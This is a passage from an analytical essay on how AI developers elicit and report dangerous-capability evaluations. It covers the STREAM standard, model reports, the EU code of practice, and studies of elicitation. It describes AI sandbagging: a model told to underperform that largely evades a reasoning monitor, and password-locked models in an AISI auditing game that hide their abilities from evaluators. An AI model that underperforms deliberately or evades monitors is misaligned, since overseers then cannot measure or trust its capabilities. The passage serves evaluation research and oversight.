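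This reasoning assumes that the evaluator elicited the model well on the easy test. A model that misread the answer format would also score below 60%. The imaginary developer names the relevance of the questions as its main uncertainty and doesn't mention under-elicitation, so even text written as an ideal example could lead a reader to trust a null result too much.

The falsification criterion requires the developer to state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its overall conclusion. For instance, if low scores put a model below a risk threshold, the developer says which combination of scores would have put it above. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. A developer that says it did not still gets the credit.

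OpenAI's answer to METR about the gpt-oss tests, that it had internal thresholds but would not share them, would not meet even the minimum.

The developer also has to predict how much better the model might do within three to six months as elicitation improves, and what that would mean for the risk. For an open-weight model, the prediction has to cover 12 to 24 months. This resembles METR's safety margin, but METR wanted evaluators to declare the margin sufficient, while STREAM requires only a prediction and a brief explanation.

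Under two further criteria, which cover how the decision was reached, a report should state how long safety staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreement about them. Both could matter a great deal for a null result. For example, a reader would want to know if three of eight team members thought the testing was too weak to rule out a capability.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

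In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed then available. Some other companies had published no report for their main models, or too little to compare.

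For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately graded each criterion, and all three then met to settle differences. Only one researcher initially graded the Gemini report. The researchers sent the companies the grades and considered any objections before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it.

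The table gives the number of applicable criteria that each report met at least partly. For Claude 4 and Gemini, it shows the highest count for any test.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biology questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; hazardous-knowledge questions | 5 of 19 on each |

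Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automatic grading. Of the 23, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were each met fully by at least one. No report met any of the other seven even partly, including the detailed elicitation criterion, the falsification criterion and the request for a sample question.

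So a developer that copied the best practice of its two rivals would have improved its report considerably but still told readers too little about elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld details about elicitation because those details could help attackers or had commercial value. Developers may also not have thought to include them.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can produce a misleading null result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a set of virology questions, using a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first format may have been too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers could not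 tell how much it affected the result.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was better but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts took that test in a harder format than the model did. Even so, a reader of Google's chart would probably not have guessed that the model was near expert level.

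### Model reports in 2026

The three reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The comparison below of some 2026 reports with STREAM's wording is informal and does not come from STREAM's authors.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It adds that the results are a lower bound, and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could draw out more capability.

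That statement does not meet STREAM's minimum. It names two kinds of method but not the tests they were used on, and it leaves out tools and sampling. The descriptions of two of the biology tests, virology and ProtocolQA, don't supply the missing details. OpenAI gives the number and format of the questions and the scores of human experts, but doesn't say how it prompted the model or whether the model could search the web. It does estimate the cost of running the virology test, which gives some indication of the computing effort. Both tests would probably still get zero on the elicitation criterion.

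The report is much better on refusals. OpenAI publishes each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a success:

| Biology test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores well below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. The difference comes from 16 of the 60 questions. A developer that published only the lower score would have reported a null result that came largely from safety training.

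OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it accounts only for refusals, not for weak prompts or missing tools. This matters for ProtocolQA, where Astra stayed below the threshold even after the adjustment. The low score could reflect a real weakness, but because OpenAI calls Astra its most capable broadly deployed model, a reader might also suspect a flawed test or poor elicitation. Knowing how OpenAI elicited the model would help readers distinguish between these explanations.

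The report also clarifies some points that the gpt-oss documents left unclear. OpenAI identifies 80% as the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test and 54% as the 80th-percentile expert score on ProtocolQA. It now runs the virology test in SecureBio's harder format.

The report only partly explains what results would falsify its conclusions. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High capability, and OpenAI treated it as High. It exceeded none of the four thresholds for Critical biological capability, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. A reader can infer that higher scores would have counted towards Critical, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests a model would have to pass. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had published two conditions before the release and said that meeting either would make a model Critical. Those conditions describe abilities, such as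 attacking well-defended targets given only a high-level goal, and a reader would still need to know which test results would show that a model has them.

OpenAI also published a result that weakens its own null results. When it told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had a monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

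Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and the result is not evidence that it sandbagged in the biology tests. But none of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers sandbagging, so a developer could follow the whole standard and still omit the finding.

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in the dangerous-capability evaluations behind its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the method quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random, including some from a helpful-only version, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness or any sign that Opus 4.6 was considering them. This check addresses STREAM's question about refusals and also covers sandbagging. thezvi objects that it relies partly on the model mentioning its intentions. He doubts that will last, and OpenAI's later results with Astra support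 him.

For some tests, Anthropic reports a conclusion about a well-chosen version of the model. In the summary of its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. A reader would need to know the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget to judge the size of that gap.

In the same report, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5 to conclude that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had judged in June that Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold either, but had found the decision less clear than for earlier models.

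McCaslin and colleagues accept comparisons with a reference model when human scores are unavailable, but they warn that capabilities can gradually rise to a dangerous level if each new model only has to look no worse than the last. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 carried the same risk. Uncertainty about the reference model also applies to the new one, so any under-elicitation of Mythos 5 would weaken the conclusion about Opus 5.

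### Whether the reports support their conclusions

A developer could disclose every setting and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its results. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports do not support their conclusions. Google's omission of expert scores illustrates the problem, because a reader who sees near-expert results needs to know why they are not alarming.

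In his earlier guide to good practice, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), he wrote that the main companies' elicitation seemed "quite basic" and that several biology tests were described in too little detail to assess. He ranked Google DeepMind's practices first, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but said he only weakly endorsed the ranking and had not worked out which companies' tests were good.

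In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but said it believed the elicitation gap was small. Readers could not check that belief without knowing how the scores changed once Anthropic added the techniques.

Light testing is sometimes defensible. Stein-Perlman himself accepts weak elicitation when a model is far from dangerous, provided the developer leaves a large enough safety buffer. But he warns that the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. Light testing was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than it is for Astra, which OpenAI treats as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

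Companies whose reports don't explain how scores lead to conclusions can reply that no simple rule would be right. OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it uses a holistic process. Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives less weight to thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

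Reed and colleagues accept that a holistic judgement may be justified while the science is young. They ask only that the company give an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher level of risk, and they allow it to revise that set later. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that weighs ten kinds of evidence can still say which two or three would have worried it most. If it can't name any result that would have changed its mind, its conclusion did not depend much on the tests.

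### What to withhold, and from whom

Some details of a biology test would help the wrong people. ISED, in its guidance for evaluators, makes maximum transparency the default and then lists three things that an evaluator may need to withhold:

- **Datasets with dangerous content**, such as questions and answers about making weapons.
- **Findings from adversarial testing**, since a full account of successful jailbreaks would be a set of instructions.
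- **Test questions** that future models might learn from if they were public.

The evaluator then shares as much as it safely can about what it withheld. For a hazardous dataset, it describes the dataset, including how its authors made and checked it, and perhaps gives harmless invented examples. For test questions, ISED recommends withholding a large proportion, because developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training material.

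How much to share depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks can get sensitive material under controls, and the model's developer may need the full findings to fix problems. For example, evaluators could share a jailbreak that worked in a biology test with the developer and a government institute, but tell the public only that they tried to get past the safeguards and how far they succeeded.

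Most of what a reader needs to know about elicitation effort is not on ISED's list. Prompts that get past refusals and fine-tuning data about pathogens can be dangerous to publish. But a developer could keep every prompt secret and still publish the number of attempts, the token budget, the staff hours and the number of failed techniques. These figures would tell an attacker little beyond roughly how much effort elicitation takes.

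The list also omits commercial advantage, which may be the stronger motive. Stein-Perlman thinks that companies may keep elicitation techniques secret to stay ahead of competitors, and that sharing them seems fine for safety. McCaslin and colleagues, however, don't require developers to reveal proprietary methods.

Stein-Perlman suggests how a company can show that its scaffold is good while keeping it secret. The company runs the same model with the best relevant public scaffold and publishes both scores. If its own scaffold does clearly better, the reader has some assurance without seeing the code. Alternatively, the company can use its scaffold on a public benchmark for which others have published results. This is weaker evidence, because a scaffold good at repairing software may not suit biology.

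STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a model report without losing marks if a third party provides an attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which states in the report what it can confirm. For elicitation, the third party would confirm that the work followed best practice.

Such a statement is only as informative as the third party's access and time allow. The UK's AISI contributed a section on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning to the Astra report. It listed its short testing time as one limitation and said it had been unable to complete its agentic tests. An attestation of elicitation effort would be most useful with similar detail, including how long the reviewer spent, what it saw and whether it ran anything itself. ISED would add any conflicts of interest, such as a business relationship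 with the developer.

### Later and neighbouring standards

STREAM's first version still appears to be the current one. GovAI's page for *STREAM (ChemBio)* presents the same chemical and biological standard, with a three-page template that developers can fill in. STREAM therefore has no version for the agent tests that cyber evaluations depend on, although disclosing scaffolds and token budgets matters at least as much for those tests.

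Other documents cover some of the same topics as STREAM. Before STREAM, researchers had proposed Audit Cards, which record the conditions of an evaluation, such as limits on computing and access, and whether anyone reviewed it independently. ISED refers evaluators to NIST's AI 800-2 and to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* addresses the period before release, which model reports can omit. Anthropic, for example, had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide sets out a common format for reports on the risks of internal use, including a developer's safeguards and the risks that remain. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice call for such reports.

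## What the EU code, state laws and company policies require

STREAM is voluntary. In the European Union, however, companies that build the most advanced models have legal duties under the AI Act, and the code of practice that details those duties covers elicitation directly.

The safety and security chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

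### How hard a company must try

Before a company puts such a model on the EU market, it has to carry out a full risk assessment. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires elicitation in the tests to be "at least state-of-the-art" and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples of suitable methods include using more computing power at test time, improving scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning the model and working on prompts.

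The company's evaluations must draw at least as much out of the model as the attackers in its own risk scenarios could. They must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in products the company plans to build around it. The second requirement is fairly easy to check. If a company's product kept the model's private reasoning between steps but its evaluation discarded it, as ARC Prize's Standard scaffold did, the company would struggle to argue that the test matched expected use.

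The minimum for attackers is harder to check because the company writes the scenario. In the invented task, a company that considered only a novice with one evening to work could stop at 12 of 20 programs. The code requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail, but doesn't specify how much skill, money or time an attacker should be assumed to have.

The drafters did give such figures for one group of attackers whom a company must keep from stealing its model. The group is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar profile for misuse would give evaluators a specific standard to match. OpenAI wrote a misuse profile for its gpt-oss tests.

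Appendix 3 does not apply to the lighter tests that companies run at intervals during development. A company can therefore follow the code even if an early null result came from a test with little elicitation. For the full assessment, it must add a safety margin to account for possible under-elicitation. The code lets the company set the size of that margin, as METR's 2024 guidelines did.

### Time, access and outside evaluators

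Testers need enough time, computing power, staff and access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's private reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers also need engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the score. METR counts these among what it calls spurious failures.

The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. METR had ten for Claude Opus 5.5. The code's figure is an example, so a shorter period is not automatically a breach, but a company that allowed half as long would need to justify it if it relied on the result.

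Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with the same standard of access and resources, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk.
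- **The company can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The first exception depends on good elicitation. If a company under-elicits the new model on the benchmarks, the model may look no more capable than the old one, and the company can skip the outside evaluators who might have noticed the under-elicitation. The code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement errors.

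After release, unless the same exception applies, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators could use this access to re-run a company's tests, as Google re-ran Meta's, without refusals interfering.

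### What the AI Office sees

The company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get a much shorter summary.

| Information | Report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that help explain the model's systemic risks | High-level description |
| How the company elicited the model | Required | Not mentioned |
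| Access and resources of the evaluators | Required | Not mentioned |
| Transcripts or other samples | At least five random ones per relevant evaluation | Not mentioned |
| Safety margin | Details required | Not mentioned |

A company must therefore disclose its elicitation effort to the regulator. The code goes further than STREAM in one respect, because a description of the evaluators' resources should cover their time, staff and computing budget. But the code does not specifically require a company to list the techniques that failed or state whether the score was still rising at the largest token budget. A company could describe generous resources without showing how its staff used them.

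Five random samples are also too few to check much. If 10% of a model's runs ended in a refusal, five samples would have a 59% chance of including none of them, and 50 samples would have about a 0.5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, a detailed description of the evaluations, and the company's reasons for choosing a particular method.

The timing weakens the check a little, because a company that sends an interim report can deliver the full one up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to justify the decision to proceed but doesn't have to describe the elicitation. The AI Office might therefore not learn how a company reached a null result until about three weeks after the model went on sale.

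But the company can't rely on the null result indefinitely. It must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined its case for release, such as new tools, more computing power at test time or a major improvement in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

Companies have to publish the summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore comply with the code and publish less about its elicitation than STREAM's minimum.

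### Signatures and the Commission's powers

The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026.

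A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act, but has to show this another way. For signatories, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code. However, according to the text of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2nd, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, including for giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its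 behalf, under the provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*.

This last power could allow an outside re-run that the developer cannot refuse, which METR's review of gpt-oss lacked. The UK institute has no comparable power. However, a Commission evaluation would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and the code's lead drafters had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

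The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (August 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, August 29th according to Mondaq). One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. According to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received this set, along with Commission guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

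The AI Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July. They suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The code already excludes evaluators who depend financially on the developer. A scoring system could help settle harder cases, such as Accenture's evaluation of its business partner Anthropic.

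### What companies promise in their own policies

Like the code, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework matches elicitation to the expected attackers. The main difference is that OpenAI commits to fine-tuning a model only if it will release the weights, whereas the code lists fine-tuning as an example of elicitation without that condition. OpenAI's approach may satisfy the code if the relevant attackers could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, which may change this commitment.

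Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on an overall assessment of risk, so the company can use evidence other than test scores, such as the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 that METR criticised. A survey like that would be hard to defend as state-of-the-art elicitation if it were the main evidence in a report to the AI Office.

Google has also signed the code and so accepted the same minimum for elicitation. It may have had the most of the three companies to add to its reporting, because its Gemini 2.5 Pro report met the fewest STREAM criteria in the 2025 comparison.

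Companies tend to publish which elicitation methods they used but not how extensively they applied them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the code's elicitation requirements to examine reporting by eight companies, some of which have not signed the code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Readers would still need to know the actual token limits to judge a null result.

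In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of twelve companies. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave each policy a percentage score on each of 65 criteria and combined the weighted scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A policy that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

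One criterion was whether a company's elicitation would match that of likely attackers. One policy received 75% on it even though it didn't specify the attackers' resources. The researchers graded whether the policy contained a commitment, not how much of the necessary elicitation the company did, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its written commitments. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's planned rewrite.

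### California's penalty for a broken promise

A company's wording also has legal consequences in California. The state's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

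This penalty's effect on elicitation depends on what the company has promised. If the company committed in its framework to ten attempts per task and fine-tuning by a team of six, a regulator could look for records of both. If it promised only "appropriate" elicitation, the regulator would first have to show what was appropriate. A penalty for broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, unless the law also sets a minimum for what they must contain.

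### What would count as a breach of "state of the art"?

The EU code sets a minimum, but its central phrase, "state of the art", is hard to apply. The code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that companies themselves accept as the best.

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 9 of the 20 invented programs, below the threshold of 15, and another team then gets the same model to solve 16. The re-run shows that the reported score was too low, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the EU code, because the second team might have found a trick that nobody knew about when the company ran its test.

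A dated publication would be better evidence. If researchers had already shown that the second team's scaffold worked well on similar tasks, the company would have to explain why it didn't use that scaffold. Internal records could be even more damaging, for example if they showed that engineers had recommended the scaffold and managers had rejected it because of a release date. The AI Office can look for such evidence by asking for the company's key decisions and its justification for relying on a method.

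Competitors' reports are useful mainly for showing that a company did too little. If most competitors gave their models 50 million tokens per cyber task and the company stopped at 2.5 million while its model's score was still rising, it fell short even of best practice. But matching competitors would not prove that the company had met the code. On a literal reading of the code, a method that every company accepts is only best practice, and the state of the art goes beyond that.

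The company might also point to one of the code's introductory principles, which accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This argument works for an obviously weak model, but it is circular for one that might be near the threshold, because the company would be using a null result from weak elicitation to show that it didn't need strong elicitation.

### Flexible wording and measurable duties

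The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, meaning fixed measures of compliance. The drafters chose to keep the code flexible and said that the final version was not expected to include any indicators. They had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

Later evidence supports them on technique. The UK institute found that large token budgets began to matter much more on cyber tasks around November 2025, four months after the final code came out. A token limit that looked generous in July 2025 could have given companies an official excuse for weak tests within a year. A fixed budget can also waste money, since the models in the HealthBench study stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. A company could also meet any token requirement while using a bad scaffold.

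Vague duties also have drawbacks. The SaferAI researchers found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant decisions in most companies' policies, and concluded that this wording limits what outsiders can check. They acknowledge that the flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain. A regulator would have a similar problem fining a company for falling short of a standard that nobody can state precisely. Campaigners quoted by Soares want the Commission to use its powers early, which would be easier with clearer duties.

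The code is exact about some things, such as the five samples and the six-month updates. Its drafters could have been equally exact about reporting elicitation without prescribing how to do it. The code could have let a company choose its own token budget but required it to report that budget, the hours its staff worked, the techniques that failed and the slope of the score at the largest budget. These requirements would not become outdated as methods improved. The AI Office may be able to get this information without a new code, because companies already have to describe how they elicited the model, and the lead drafters asked the office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply.

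## What a failed attempt can prove

A company can tell the AI Office everything about its elicitation and still misread a null result. Suppose a model makes thirty attempts at one of the invented practice programs and fails every time. The failures could have at least five explanations, and different evidence bears on each.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model was unlucky | A success when the evaluator repeats the test | Many more attempts without a success |
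| The elicitation was too weak | Refusals or tool errors in the transcripts; a score still rising with the token budget | Several teams with different methods reach the same score |
| The test was broken | Skilled people fail too; the scorer rejects correct answers | A person solves the task with the same files and tools |
| The model held back | A jump in the score after training on one or two correct examples | No jump after good training on the same kind of task |
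| The model lacks the ability | Competent attempts that always break down at the same hard step | A success in any fair set-up |

Evaluators mostly conclude that a model lacks an ability by ruling out other explanations for its failure, and they also have to decide what counts as a fair set-up. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. If the task is translating French words, an evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. They acknowledge that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later find a better prompt. The definition also leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring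 out, so it is too narrow for a model whose weights are public.

### What zero successes rule out

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to deal with, because an evaluator can calculate how much of it is plausible. By the same reasoning as for pass@k, a model with success rate p fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

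(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a handful of attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of failed runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 failed runs, the limit is 9.5% per run. If the true success rate were higher, the evaluator would see 30 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

At a 9.5% success rate per try, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.095)^20, or about 86%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tries.

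| Runs, all failed | Upper limit per run | Chance of a success in 20 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 569 | 0.5% | 10% |

To bring the upper bound on the attacker's chance down to 10%, the evaluator would need 569 failures in a row. The UK institute's long cyber runs cost $10 each on average, so this many runs would cost about $5,700 for one task and about $400,000 for a suite of 71.

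Evaluators might try to save money by pooling runs from different tasks. If a model fails three attempts at each of ten tasks, the limit of 9.5% applies to its average success rate across the ten. For any one of those tasks, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. An attacker who can choose the target cares more about the model's success rate on its best task than about its average.

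The attacker's figures are also correct only if the tries are independent. If the tries tend to fail in similar ways, as gpt-oss's did on hacking challenges, the real chance of success over 20 tries could be lower than the table shows.

The calculation covers only chance under one fixed set-up, so it provides no information about a prompt, scaffold or token budget that the evaluator didn't try. On Meta's buffer overflow tests, Google's scaffold raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.02 to 0.99 with the same number of attempts. Another thousand attempts with Meta's prompt would have made the estimate for that prompt more precise without revealing that the model could score 0.99.

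### Testing the method on a known ability

Evaluators can find out whether their elicitation is strong enough by trying it on a model they know has a hidden ability. Medical laboratories similarly check a test on samples they know are infected.

The results can change how far a null result should lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the evaluator's method has found 80% of the hidden abilities in trial models. After a null result, the reader's estimate should fall to about 5%. If the method had found only 10% of them, the estimate should fall only to about 18%, and the reader would have learned almost nothing from the evaluation. An evaluator who has never tried the method on a known ability can't say which of these cases is closer to the truth.

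Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model for this purpose. They fine-tuned a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the model showed its full ability, so they knew how much ability they had to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password, on tasks that included writing code, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code.

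Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. When answers were long, as in coding, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the other areas.

Demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective. The locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its own full ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

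The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward. An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but can't write one may therefore miss an ability that a few demonstrations would have revealed.

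A later benchmark, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), compared several methods on password-locked models and on models with a tougher lock, circuit breaking, which alters a model's internal states as well as its answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter and colleagues found prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal states in a chosen direction while it runs, failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

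### The UK institute's auditing game

In those studies, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something, but a real evaluator has to interpret a low score without knowing whether the model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with a contest between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a much smaller model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

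In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal states, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The rules rewarded high confidence, so the team probably exaggerated.)

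One of those honest models, Yew, was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. Its low scores reflected its real ability, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and took ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. Evaluators can therefore mistake a real lack of ability for concealment, which is the opposite of the error that safety policies are meant to prevent.

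Prompting was misleading because honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers when the team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar had learned to make the same kinds of mistakes as a real weak model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Mahran's proof that no behavioural test can detect perfect imitation concerns an ideal case, but Cedar's imitation was close enough to fool a capable team.

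In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on a single correct example from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time before it could do this for capture-the-flag challenges, the only tasks on which Oak was sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's scores on those challenges, so the team became less suspicious of it. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

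After the game, the researchers ran the missing training experiment, and Oak's capture-the-flag score rose by about 35 percentage points. A few more hours of work would probably have exposed Oak. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training must also have taught the model something or drawn out ability it was not deliberately hiding.

Honest models sometimes improved after this training too, one by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a jump in the score is poor proof of sandbagging. This limitation matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the evaluator mainly needs to know how high the score can go. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Developers also need to check that the model hasn't just memorised what it was trained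 on. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the computer opponent always played the same way, so copying one winning game was enough.

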